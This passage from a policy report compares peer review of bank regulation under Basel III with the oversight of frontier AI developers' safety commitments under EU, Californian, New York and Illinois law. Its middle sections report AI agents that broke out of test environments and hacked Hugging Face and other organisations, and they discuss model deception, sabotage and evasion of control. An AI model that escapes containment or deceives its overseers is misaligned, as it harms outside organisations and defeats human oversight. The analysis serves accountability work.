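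|---|---|---|
| Basel III | Yes | Most of the 2010 standards adopted, often late; 2017 standards incomplete |
| Largest institutions and their resolution | Yes | Significant progress, with gaps in funding, legal powers and bail-in |
| Pay at financial firms | Yes | Banks ahead of insurers and asset managers |
| Finance outside banks | Yes | Uneven, with gaps for money market funds and open-ended funds |
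| Over-the-counter derivatives | Yes | Largely complete |
| Other reforms after the crisis | No | Well advanced, with some noticeable gaps |

Basel III shows that repeated attention can do little to speed up implementation. Between 2009 and 2024, the G20 mentioned the Basel III framework 27 times in its communiqués, welcoming progress and urging full implementation. In May 2025, the governors and heads of supervision who oversee the Basel Committee unanimously repeated that they expected full implementation as soon as possible. The FSB nevertheless projected that Basel III would take nearly 20 years from its start to be fully implemented. It said the delay was more than a matter of timing, because the financial system keeps changing in the meantime.

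Only a few jurisdictions had yet to finalise the 2017 standards for credit risk, operational risk and the output floor, but some gaps were material when measured by the size of the banking systems affected, because the United States was one of those jurisdictions. The American agencies had proposed rules in 2023 that failed to win public acceptance, and had announced no new timetable. The UK planned to start applying the standards at the beginning of 2027. On market risk, the UK and the EU had finished their rules but postponed them, and Argentina and Australia had taken no steps.

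Even a simple percentage of jurisdictions can mislead. In one chart, the FSB counted its five EU members separately, although the same EU regulation binds the banks of all five. A single EU decision therefore changed the chart's count by five jurisdictions. Anyone who publishes a count of compliant countries or companies has to decide whether to weight them, and the choice can change the result.

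British and European officials explained their delays on market risk partly by the uncertainty over American rules. They reasoned that a bank that has to hold more capital than its American rivals may lose business to them. Peer review relies on governments comparing themselves with one another, which proponents hope will lead to what the FSB calls a "race to the top". But the same comparison can spread delay when a large member falls behind, because the others then have a reason to wait.

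### The search for causes

The interim report suggested two possible causes but tested neither. Governments had adopted the reforms agreed soon after the financial crisis more fully than later ones, perhaps because the memory of the crisis was fresh. The COVID-19 pandemic might also have shifted regulators' attention. Neither has much to do with the quality of the monitoring. If fading memory is the main cause, better reviews might slow the decline, but they would have to counter a change in what voters and politicians worry about.

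The plan for the follow-up changed. When it appointed Quarles in June 2025, the FSB (2025) expected a final report in 2026 that would assess its monitoring tools and recommend improvements. In the foreword to its March 2026 annual report, the FSB (2026) described a slowdown in implementation and expected the next phase to identify root causes. The second report, *G20 Implementation Monitoring Review: 2026 report*, appeared in October 2026. The FSB says it is about how the process of developing policy can help improve implementation.

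Monitoring starts once members have agreed a text, but some of the problems may arise while they are writing it. The interim report had already listed faults that monitoring might reveal: flaws in a policy, requirements set at the wrong level, or a failure to account for conditions in particular countries. If officials agree to a standard that their legislature will not pass, or that their largest banks will fight for a decade, frequent reviews will mostly report the same gap each time. The EU's exemptions from the CVA charge are a good example.

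The remedy could encourage standards that every member finds easy to adopt, which would produce high implementation rates but might do little for financial stability. The FSB's recommendations already give countries a good deal of flexibility, and a standard setter that judged itself by the rate of adoption would be tempted to give them more.

### Why the effect of review is hard to isolate

None of this evidence shows how much change the reviews caused. All members of the Basel Committee and the FSB accept review, so there is no group of similar countries that agreed to the same standards without being reviewed. Countries outside the two bodies cannot serve as a comparison, mainly because they did not make the same commitments, but also because they differ in too many other ways.

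Comparing areas of reform doesn't show whether close monitoring works either. Derivatives reform and Basel III were both monitored closely as priorities, yet only one is largely complete, so close monitoring cannot explain the difference. The reforms without priority are well advanced, but this doesn't show that close monitoring is useless, because the priority list contains some of the most complex and contested reforms, which might have gone even worse with less attention.

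Reviews may also have much of their effect before they begin. A regulator that knows foreign experts will compare its rules with the Basel text line by line has a reason to follow the text when drafting. A deviation prevented this way never appears, so the review gets no credit for it. Reviews can also get too much credit, because an amendment made during an assessment may only bring forward a change that was coming anyway.

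Researchers might be able to use RCAP's timetable to estimate whether reviews lead governments to amend their rules. Because the Committee reviews countries at different times, researchers could compare how often governments amend their rules while under review and while waiting their turn. The comparison would be imperfect, since countries know their dates in advance and the Committee does not assign them at random, but it would be better than only counting amendments in countries under review. Whoever sets up a review of AI developers could make a similar comparison easier by recording what each company does before announcing the first assessment.

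On the evidence so far, reviews produce a reliable public account of where national rules fall short, and they probably speed up changes that the authorities are willing to make. There is little sign that they can overcome determined opposition in a large jurisdiction.

### Who checks the banks

RCAP assessors review a country's rules but do not verify what its banks do. A country can get the top grade even if one of its banks breaks the rules, or obeys them and still fails.

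Switzerland received the top grade for its capital rules in 2013. In March 2023, customers lost so much confidence in Credit Suisse, one of the country's two largest banks, that the government arranged its sale to UBS over a weekend. Days earlier, the Swiss authorities had stated that the bank met its capital and liquidity requirements. The 2013 grade was correct, but it covered only the rules and should not have been read as reassurance about Swiss banks. The FSB does credit the reforms already in place with helping to shield the global banking system from a more severe crisis that spring.

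National supervisors are responsible for checking individual banks. They can demand internal records, question managers and send in inspectors. If they find a problem, they can order the bank to fix it, require more capital or restrict its business. As a last resort, the authorities can withdraw its licence. The FSAP considers how well supervisors do this work, but it is a judgement about a country and doesn't tell the public whether any particular bank is sound.

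A bank that operates in many countries has many supervisors, and none of them sees the whole bank. Its home country's supervisor therefore convenes a supervisory college, where authorities from the main countries in which the bank does business exchange information and coordinate their plans. The college is generally not a regulator, and each member keeps its own legal powers. Members share information on condition that the others keep it confidential.

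Every year since 2011, the FSB and the Basel Committee have identified 29 or 30 global systemically important banks, whose failure would do serious damage across borders. The home and host authorities of each bank plan for its failure together in a crisis management group. In the FSB's resolvability assessments, the authorities consider whether they could resolve the bank without disrupting the financial system or using taxpayers' money. These assessments are the closest the FSB comes to reviewing individual firms, but they cover preparations for failure, not compliance with the Basel standards.

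Very little of this reaches the public. The FSB names the banks on its list but publishes only a summary of the results of the resolvability assessments. Supervisors generally keep their ratings and inspection findings secret, and colleges do not publish their discussions. Outsiders usually learn the details only after a disaster. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as comparable banks. The public learned this the following month, when the Federal Reserve released the material in a review of its own failings.

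Bank supervisors have serious reasons for secrecy. Depositors can withdraw their money in hours, so a published warning could cause the failure it warned about. Banks may also be more open with inspectors who will not repeat what they hear. But these reasons do not apply to every finding. In 2022 the Bank of England published its findings on how well eight major British banks had prepared for resolution and named three with shortcomings: HSBC, Lloyds and Standard Chartered. No run followed. The Federal Reserve also publishes the results of its annual stress tests, including its estimate of each large bank's losses in a severe recession.

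The public can tolerate some secrecy about banks because a supervisor who finds a fault in private can order the bank to correct it. Nobody has that power over an AI developer's voluntary commitments, so if a review of them were confidential, the developer could ignore the findings and the public would not know there were any. Adding reviewers of countries above the reviewers of companies would not help until the company reviewers have the access and authority that bank supervisors have.

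## Who can examine an AI developer today

No regulator enforces the Seoul commitments themselves, but some can now act on the safety frameworks that companies wrote to fulfil them. Since January 2026, California law has required large developers to follow their own published frameworks. The European Commission gained the power to examine developers' models in August 2026, New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028. AI developers therefore have several official assessors, with very different powers to demand evidence and duties to tell the public what they find.

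### Europe's AI Act

The European Commission has the widest powers. The AI Act's rules on general-purpose models apply to any company that offers such a model in the EU, including American and Chinese companies. Every provider must document its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content used for training, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Providers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, such as biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws.

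The European Commission's AI Office enforces these rules. In its guidance on the new powers, the Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues" with providers its first tool of choice and reserves formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. The office has held such dialogues since 2025.

If talks fail, the office can demand documents, and if those are insufficient, it can evaluate the model. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, it can also evaluate a model to investigate a large-scale risk, particularly after an alert from its scientific panel. It must consult a board of member states' representatives before any evaluation, and it can appoint independent experts to carry it out.

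The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission, when it evaluates a model, require access to the source code, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the model's weights, which are the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves. The Commission can ask for every level of access that the developer's own employees have. It can also make the developer switch off any logging of the evaluators' activity where this is necessary to keep the evaluation confidential. Otherwise, the developer might learn what the evaluators were looking for.

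The Commission can also impose the heaviest penalties. It can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The Commission can also restrict or withdraw a model. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if initial evidence suggests that the provider has broken the Act.

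### The Code of Practice

Most of these powers concern legal duties, but one comes close to a review of voluntary commitments. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, describes how a provider can meet the Act's requirements, and companies choose whether to sign it. Signatories to its safety and security chapter promise to write a safety framework, give it to the EU's AI Office and report to the office on each of their most advanced models. *Article 89*, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, allows the office to monitor providers' compliance with the Act, "including their adherence to approved codes of practice".

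The Code is separate from the Seoul commitments, though, and their lists of signatories differ. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed both. When the Code opened for signature in 2025, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Meta still has to comply with the Act, but it must show its compliance in another way. The Commission cannot fine a signatory merely for departing from the Code. It has to establish a breach of the Act, although a departure from the Code would presumably help its case.

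The Commission can also make a developer's commitments legally binding if the developer offers them in response to a request to reduce a large-scale risk. If the developer then breaks them, the Commission can reopen the case. This power does not cover commitments that a developer only announces at a summit.

Very little of this has to become public. Article 92 doesn't require evaluations to be published, and the implementing regulation protects business secrets and other confidential information that the Commission obtains for its proceedings. The Code asks signatories to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only if this is necessary to assess or reduce large-scale risks. The AI Office doesn't have to publish a yearly account of how well each signatory keeps to the Code, though it could probably do so without revealing any secrets.

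### The first European cases

The Commission may soon use its formal powers for the first time against two leading developers. In the summer of 2026, AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own, broke out of test environments at OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and Anthropic's attacked three organisations. In October, *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cited a Euronews report that the AI Office was investigating both companies.

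Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission had not opened formal proceedings as of 6 December, so "investigating" was a loose word for what it was doing. People familiar with the matter had told Bloomberg that proceedings could start in December or slip to January. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies.

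Legal experts questioned whether the Commission could act on these incidents, because both happened during testing and the Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a company puts a model on the market. The people who spoke to Bloomberg thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The Act gives this view some support, because it requires providers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce risks that come from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. It is less clear whether that duty already applies to a model that nobody outside the company can use.

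The scope of the exemption also affects how far the Act can be used to check the Seoul commitments, in which companies promised to assess risks across a model's whole life, including before release. If the exemption covers everything up to release, the Commission cannot use its best evidence-gathering powers for that period, when some of the most important promises apply.

The AI Office may also have too few staff. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended having at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The scientific panel's 60 independent experts advise the office but do not replace its staff.

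### California and the duty to follow one's own framework

California's law is weaker than the AI Act in most respects, but it applies more directly to a company's own promises. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, places its main duties on developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a model could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must help someone make a weapon of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade control.

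The penalty clause, now California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, clearly separates the duty to comply from the duty to publish. A large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework" faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, whereas under the Seoul text it would have risked only criticism.

How much this requires of a developer depends on what its framework says. The framework must cover ten subjects, from capability thresholds to cybersecurity, but the developer only has to describe how it "approaches" each one, and the law does not set the thresholds. The state can catch a developer breaking a promise to stop training whenever a model passes a specific test, but it will struggle to prove that a developer broke a promise to consider appropriate measures. The duty to comply therefore gives cautious developers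 a reason to write vaguer frameworks.

A developer can also change its framework without anyone's approval, so it could lower a target it expects to miss. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires the developer to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. The public may therefore be holding the developer to a framework it has already replaced for up to a month. The justification is still useful to a reviewer because it commits the developer to a reason that others can examine.

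SB 53 does not assign any official to check whether developers follow their frameworks. Only the Attorney General can sue, and that office must first find out that something is wrong. A whistleblower might report the problem, since the law protects employees who work on these risks, or the office might use its general investigative powers. The law also forbids materially false or misleading claims by a developer about following its framework, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith.

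Large developers also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, normally every three months, and must report critical safety incidents to it within 15 days. The public cannot see these documents. From 2027 the office will produce an annual report on incidents, but only with anonymised and aggregated information, so readers will not be able to tell which companies had them.

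The definition of an incident is also narrow. It covers stolen model weights and loss of control only if someone is killed or injured. An agent that escaped from a test and hacked another company without hurting anyone would probably count only if it had deceived its developer to get around the controls. The deception would also have to happen outside a test designed to provoke it, and in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. A California Assembly committee analysis of the pending bill called it a "very light-touch approach" that focused on transparency. That fairly describes most of the law, but not the duty to comply.

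### New York's new office

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is similar but has an office to run it. It uses the same thresholds for computing power and revenue. It also requires large developers to publish and follow a framework, but they must describe "in detail" how they handle each subject. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state's Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

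The new office will be part of the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks chartered in New York. Large developers must file a statement of who owns them and whom to contact before they can develop, deploy or operate any of the most powerful models in the state. They will also share the office's costs and must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The office could become a real supervisor, since it will have a steady income and belong to a department that is used to examining companies. But the Act mostly has it receive and review reports, and doesn't require regular inspections.

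From 2028 the office must send the governor and legislative leaders an annual report. The office will anonymise information about incidents, as in California, but it must also report anything else it considers relevant to the safety of these models. That might allow the office, if its leaders choose, to describe how well each named company follows its framework, as long as it protects trade secrets, security and other information that the law keeps confidential.

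### Yearly audits in Illinois

Illinois will come closest to a regular, published review of individual companies. Governor JB Pritzker signed its law in July 2026. The law is "modeled substantially" on the other two (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026) but adds an independent audit. Parts of it take effect in January 2027, and the duties to have a framework and an annual audit begin a year later (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

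Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), the developer hires and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment must not depend on the audit's result. The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published, but the developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and take no copies.

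The auditor then reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law's section on frameworks. That section requires the developer to follow its own framework, so the audit checks whether the company did what it promised. The report must explain any material deviations, assess the company's internal controls, describe the audit method and disclose the auditors' conflicts of interest. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. A developer that skips the audit or breaks its own framework faces the same maximum penalties as in New York.

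Like an RCAP assessment, an Illinois audit involves a written standard, a list of deviations, a judgement of whether they are material and a published report. But each Illinois auditor will use the client's own framework as the standard, so the standard will differ between developers. Suppose that one developer promises to have outsiders test every model but misses one release in ten, while another promises only to consider outside testing and never arranges any. The auditors might find a material deviation at the first developer and none at the second, although the first has done far more testing. Readers who compared the two reports would then wrongly conclude that the second developer had the better record on testing.

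The state may not see much more than the public does. The law requires developers to send officials the redacted report and, on request, to give them access to it "with redactions". But another clause exempts unredacted audit reports in the state's possession from freedom-of-information requests, so the legislature evidently thought officials might obtain one. The audit also does not cover the duties to report incidents and protect whistleblowers, which are in other sections of the law. The state will, however, publish a list of the large developers that have filed the required disclosure statements, so outsiders will be able to see when a company on the list has no audit.

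### Institutes that test models by agreement

Britain and the United States each have a government body that tests advanced models but cannot compel developers to cooperate. Britain's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, is part of the government's technology department. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of NIST, the national standards agency. In August 2024, under an earlier name, the American body signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after release.

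Under these agreements, the two institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release in late 2024, and published reports on what the models could do in areas such as biology and hacking. The American institute has also tested models without an agreement. In September 2025 it published a critical evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. It could run these models on its own computers because DeepSeek lets anyone download them.

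Such an evaluation can be valuable evidence about whether a company kept a commitment. If a company claims its model is well below a danger threshold and government scientists find otherwise, somebody should ask whether the company followed its framework. But the institutes evaluate models and do not rule on whether a company kept its commitments. They have no duty to test every model or publish every result. A developer that dislikes the findings can decline to take part next time, which gives an institute a reason to be tactful in public.

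### China's register of AI services

Chinese developers face compulsory checks, but mostly for reasons other than finding out whether they keep their commitments. Under rules that took effect in August 2023, a company must complete a security assessment and register its algorithm before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, and other authorities can inspect providers and require them to explain their training data and algorithms. The authorities can also issue warnings, order corrections and suspend a service, and other laws provide for further penalties.

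The assessment largely covers what a service tells its users. A technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee issued in 2024 lists 31 risks, including political content, discrimination and breaches of privacy. Companies must draw at least 1,000 questions from a test bank, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. This sets the same numerical standard for every company, which the Western laws don't do, but it measures a different kind of safety from the one companies promised at Seoul.

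China's regulator publishes a register that names services and their providers but does not grade them. China also has voluntary commitments that are closer to the Seoul text. A state-backed industry alliance organised one set, which 17 companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and Huawei, signed in December 2024. Registering a service does not show that its provider has kept these commitments.

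### Exactly what is missing

The table compares the powers in force or due to take effect. "Large developers" are those above the American thresholds for computing power and revenue.

| Authority | Companies covered | Evidence it can demand | What it judges | What must be published | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Providers of general-purpose models in the EU | Documents and access to models, including weights | Legal duties, and adherence to the Code by those who signed it | No evaluations | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher; withdrawal of the model |
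| California | Large developers | Incident reports and risk summaries | Legal duties, including following one's own framework | Frameworks; anonymised incident reports | $1 million per violation |
| New York, from 2027 | Large developers | Much the same, plus a disclosure statement | Much the same | Frameworks; the office's annual report goes to state leaders | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois, audits from 2028 | Large developers | Auditor sees all necessary materials; state receives a redacted report | Much the same, through an auditor | Frameworks; redacted audit reports | $1 million, then $3 million |
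| US and UK institutes | Developers that agree | Nothing | Models | Nothing | None |
| Chinese regulators | Providers of public generative AI services | Assessments; explanations of data and algorithms | Mainly content and security | Names of registered services | Suspension, plus penalties under other laws |

None of these authorities has to publish regular, comparable assessments of whether each signatory has done what it signed up to do. Illinois will have regular, published audits, but they won't be comparable. The AI Office could assess all the Code's signatories against the same text, but it doesn't have to do so regularly or publish the results. Penalties are no substitute for such assessments. When an Attorney General sues one company, the public learns nothing about the others, and a year without lawsuits could mean that every company complied or that nobody checked.

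The main duties of all three state laws also don't apply to a Seoul signatory with revenue below $500 million, or to one that has never trained a large enough model, even though small signatories made the same promises as large ones. Such a company may still have duties under the AI Act if it offers models in Europe.

At Seoul, the companies promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds. None of the three state laws requires a framework to contain that promise. If a company includes it, the state can enforce it, but the company could also delete it, publish its reasons within 30 days, and pass its next audit in Illinois.

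## Fixing the text a developer is judged against

Before an Illinois auditor can check anything in 2028, someone has to decide which document counts as the standard. Basel's assessors rarely face this question because the Committee publishes a single numbered text, and a country under review can change its own rules but not that text. An AI developer writes its own safety framework, decides what the words mean and can amend them at any time, yet the reviewer has to judge the developer against that framework.

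### What the frameworks have in common

METR compared the twelve frameworks that developers had published by December 2025 and found nine recurring elements. All twelve describe safeguards for released models, some form of accountability and a way of updating the document. Eleven cover the protection of model weights against theft. Nine set capability thresholds, nine state when the company would hold back a release, and nine specify when or how often it will test its models. Eight give conditions for halting development. Only seven commit to testing a model in a way that brings out its full abilities, although a weak test can make any model look safe.

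A count like this cannot show how demanding each element is. Biological weapons, for example, are among the most common subjects, but companies set different thresholds for them. A model reaches OpenAI's threshold if it gives a novice meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. It reaches Google DeepMind's if it helps people with low to medium resources enough to increase the expected harm "at severe scale". A model could reach one threshold and not the other, so "below its own threshold" does not mean the same thing at both companies.

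A single company may also have several texts. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports that Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy California's law shortly before the law took effect. Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that has accused several developers of breaking their frameworks, describes the legal document as much thinner than Anthropic's voluntary policy, with no binding safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) explains that the company deals with some legal duties in separate documents to keep the main policy focused on its most important measures. That is reasonable, but an auditor who checked only the legal document could pass the company without reading the promises it is best known for. A review should therefore start by listing every published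 document in which the developer makes safety promises, with dates and version numbers.

### Yes-or-no tests

A usable criterion states who must do what by when, what evidence would show that they did it, and what counts as failure. Two assessors can test a criterion by applying it separately and comparing their answers. The table gives draft criteria for three of the Seoul commitments.

| Promise | Yes-or-no test | What the reviewer must settle first |
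|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework before the summit in France | On the day before the summit, did the company's website carry a framework with at least one capability threshold and a response to it? | Whether a draft counts |
| Assess risks before release | For each new version, did the company finish a dated evaluation of that version before outsiders could use it? | What counts as a new version |
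| Do not deploy a model whose risks exceed the company's threshold | Before release, did the company record whether the model had reached each threshold, and were the safeguards its framework requires working that day? | What to do when the company is unsure |

Even the easiest of these tests changes the results. METR's count of twelve falls to nine if a framework must contain a capability threshold, because the frameworks from Naver, Cohere and Nvidia had none. The status of drafts matters too. xAI's first version, in February 2025, consisted largely of placeholders, according to Gallagher, and a fuller one followed in August.

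Google's Deep Think shows why "new version" needs a definition. In February 2026 Google updated this reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model, and it scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google promises in its framework to run new evaluations after a material increase in performance. When the Midas Project asked about these evaluations, Google replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing ones applied, and later added that it had done further tests. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own report, and Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had already been running on a new model. If the criterion had defined a new version by its weights, or by a stated gain on a named benchmark, there would have been less to argue about.

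OpenAI and Anthropic have both applied stricter safeguards to models when they could not rule out that the models had crossed a threshold. A reviewer should likewise treat a threshold as crossed when a developer cannot rule it out, because otherwise the developer would benefit from testing its models badly.

Numbers make a promise easier to check. xAI's framework barred the release of any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a benchmark called MASK. A week after publishing it, xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9% and argued that the limit did not apply to coding models. A later model scored 49%. Outsiders could spot the problem only because xAI had published a number. But a criterion also has to state which models it covers, and an exact limit tempts a developer to aim just under it.

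Some promises are too vague to test. At Seoul the companies promised enough resources for internal safety governance, but a reviewer cannot test for "enough". A reviewer who picked a figure would be judging companies against the reviewer's own standard. It is better to list such a promise as untestable, because passing it by default would reward companies for vague drafting.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

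On 5 February 2026 OpenAI published its report on GPT-5.3-Codex, a new coding model and the first it treated as "High" for cybersecurity under its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. Within days the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the framework and therefore California law, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*. According to the group, a High rating required safeguards against misbehaviour by the model itself, such as deceiving its developers or sabotaging research, and OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

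OpenAI defended itself in a note near the end of its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the report that came with the model. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and explained that it had meant to require these safeguards only for a model that also has long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It believed that this model did not. The reasoning makes technical sense, since a model that is good at hacking but cannot pursue a goal for long is less likely to carry out sabotage. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and found nothing ambiguous in them. The Midas Project added that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release.

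The critics seem to have the better case on the wording. OpenAI concedes that its text could suggest that the safeguards apply regardless of autonomy, and it promised to state the extra condition more explicitly in future. A reviewer should not have to work out what the drafters originally intended, which outsiders cannot know.

Even on OpenAI's own reading, the evidence was thin. The company acknowledged that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. It also reported that testers at the American government's institute saw the model make progress on difficult tasks after tens of hours of analysis. Experts were working with the model, so this doesn't prove that it was autonomous, but an outside reviewer would have wanted to ask about it. OpenAI also conceded that its monitoring of internal use worked only after the fact and would not have been adequate for a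 formal report on safeguards. If the critics' reading is correct, this concession comes close to admitting a breach.

The outcome therefore depended almost entirely on what one passage meant, and nobody with authority publicly ruled on it. The office of California's Attorney General would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

A similar argument broke out in July, after OpenAI's models hacked into Hugging Face. The framework has a higher level, "Critical", at which OpenAI promised to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…*, quoted several experts who thought the models had reached it. But one part of the definition requires a model to exploit unknown security flaws "of all severity levels". Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, thought the models met the definition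 on a plain reading, but admitted that this phrase might require more severe flaws than those used in the attack. OpenAI did not answer the question. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* named Astra as the first model it had designated Critical, so GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the break-in, had not received that rating. No outside body was responsible for deciding whether it should have.

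### How Anthropic rewrote its promise to stop

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risks acceptable. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, no longer makes that commitment unconditionally. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry.

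Under the new text, Anthropic will delay development or release in two situations, both involving models that could dramatically speed up research. In the first, it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that catastrophic risk is contained, and Anthropic has not yet matched them. The company admits it will often lack the information to tell whether either applies, and an outside reviewer would know even less about the competitors.

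Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. First, its thresholds had proved more ambiguous than it expected. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. Second, governments had moved slowly on safety. Third, some of the later safeguards, such as protecting model weights from the most capable states, might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace.

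Under the new policy, Anthropic must now also publish a roadmap of safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on its models' risks. Outside experts must review the report in some circumstances.

Critics focused on what Anthropic had removed from its Responsible Scaling Policy. The expert panel for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) complained of a "moving goalpost", and the institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped pledges to pause. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a defence from inside the company, pointed out that Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy, but accepted that the company was responsible for the impression that it had made a binding promise. A commenter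 on another copy of that post recalled more than a dozen times when employees had described the policy as binding.

Both sides can be right. Anthropic's policy allowed it to make revisions, so this one may not have broken the policy. But people had relied on the old promise, and a review that checked Anthropic only against the policy in force at the time could find it fully compliant both before and after the change.

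### Smaller amendments

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026. Two of the revisions changed the meaning of one threshold. Version 3.0 had set it at the point where a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. Version 3.1 clarified that this meant progress in what AI can do, not researchers' productivity. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a developer has not crossed the threshold if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if it would be dramatically slower without AI tools.

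If progress would have fallen to half its old pace without AI, and AI tools bring it back to the old pace, then AI has doubled the rate of progress, but the July text does not count that doubling. Anthropic explains that it wants to detect the start of dramatic self-improvement, and that steady progress may just continue. The change may well express the original aim better, but it also makes the threshold harder to cross.

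METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models of 15 July had already passed an early warning threshold. By November it was still difficult to say whether the company had crossed it. Anthropic's report on its newest model, dated 9 November, stated with some uncertainty that the model had not met the threshold. The next day, the company told investors that it had met the threshold, based on the models it expected to build. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) noted that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. A reviewer would still have to know which statement triggers the safeguards.

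OpenAI had the opposite problem, because its text had fallen behind events. In August 2026 it announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, most of which dated from 2023, because of the Hugging Face attack and signs that Astra might be Critical. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI had already made new monitoring compulsory for its most capable training runs, which required about 20% extra computing. According to OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company was still working on a framework to codify its new practices at the end of September. So for at least several weeks, parts of its announced practice were stricter than its formal text.

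### A common minimum

The Basel Committee sets minimum standards that countries can exceed, and AI developers could have something similar. A short common text would require every developer's framework to name, for each danger on an agreed list, the threshold, the test for it, the person who decides and what the company does next. The EU's Code of Practice already does part of this by requiring measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached.

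Gallagher would have an independent body draft the text, like the Financial Accounting Standards Board, a nonprofit that writes American accounting rules under a federal regulator's oversight. OpenAI has also proposed shared thresholds, arguing that a developer that holds back alone can fall behind its competitors. But according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company did not say where the first threshold should be or how a developer would pass.

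A common text takes time to negotiate and will probably be weak if every developer must agree to it. Companies may also do only the minimum it requires. The policy writer Dean Ball has argued that AI changes too quickly for policymakers to define the best standards. This is a good reason to start with what a framework must specify, rather than how high each threshold should be. Even that would make the frameworks easier to compare, though it would not stop a company from specifying something undemanding.

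### Which version applies

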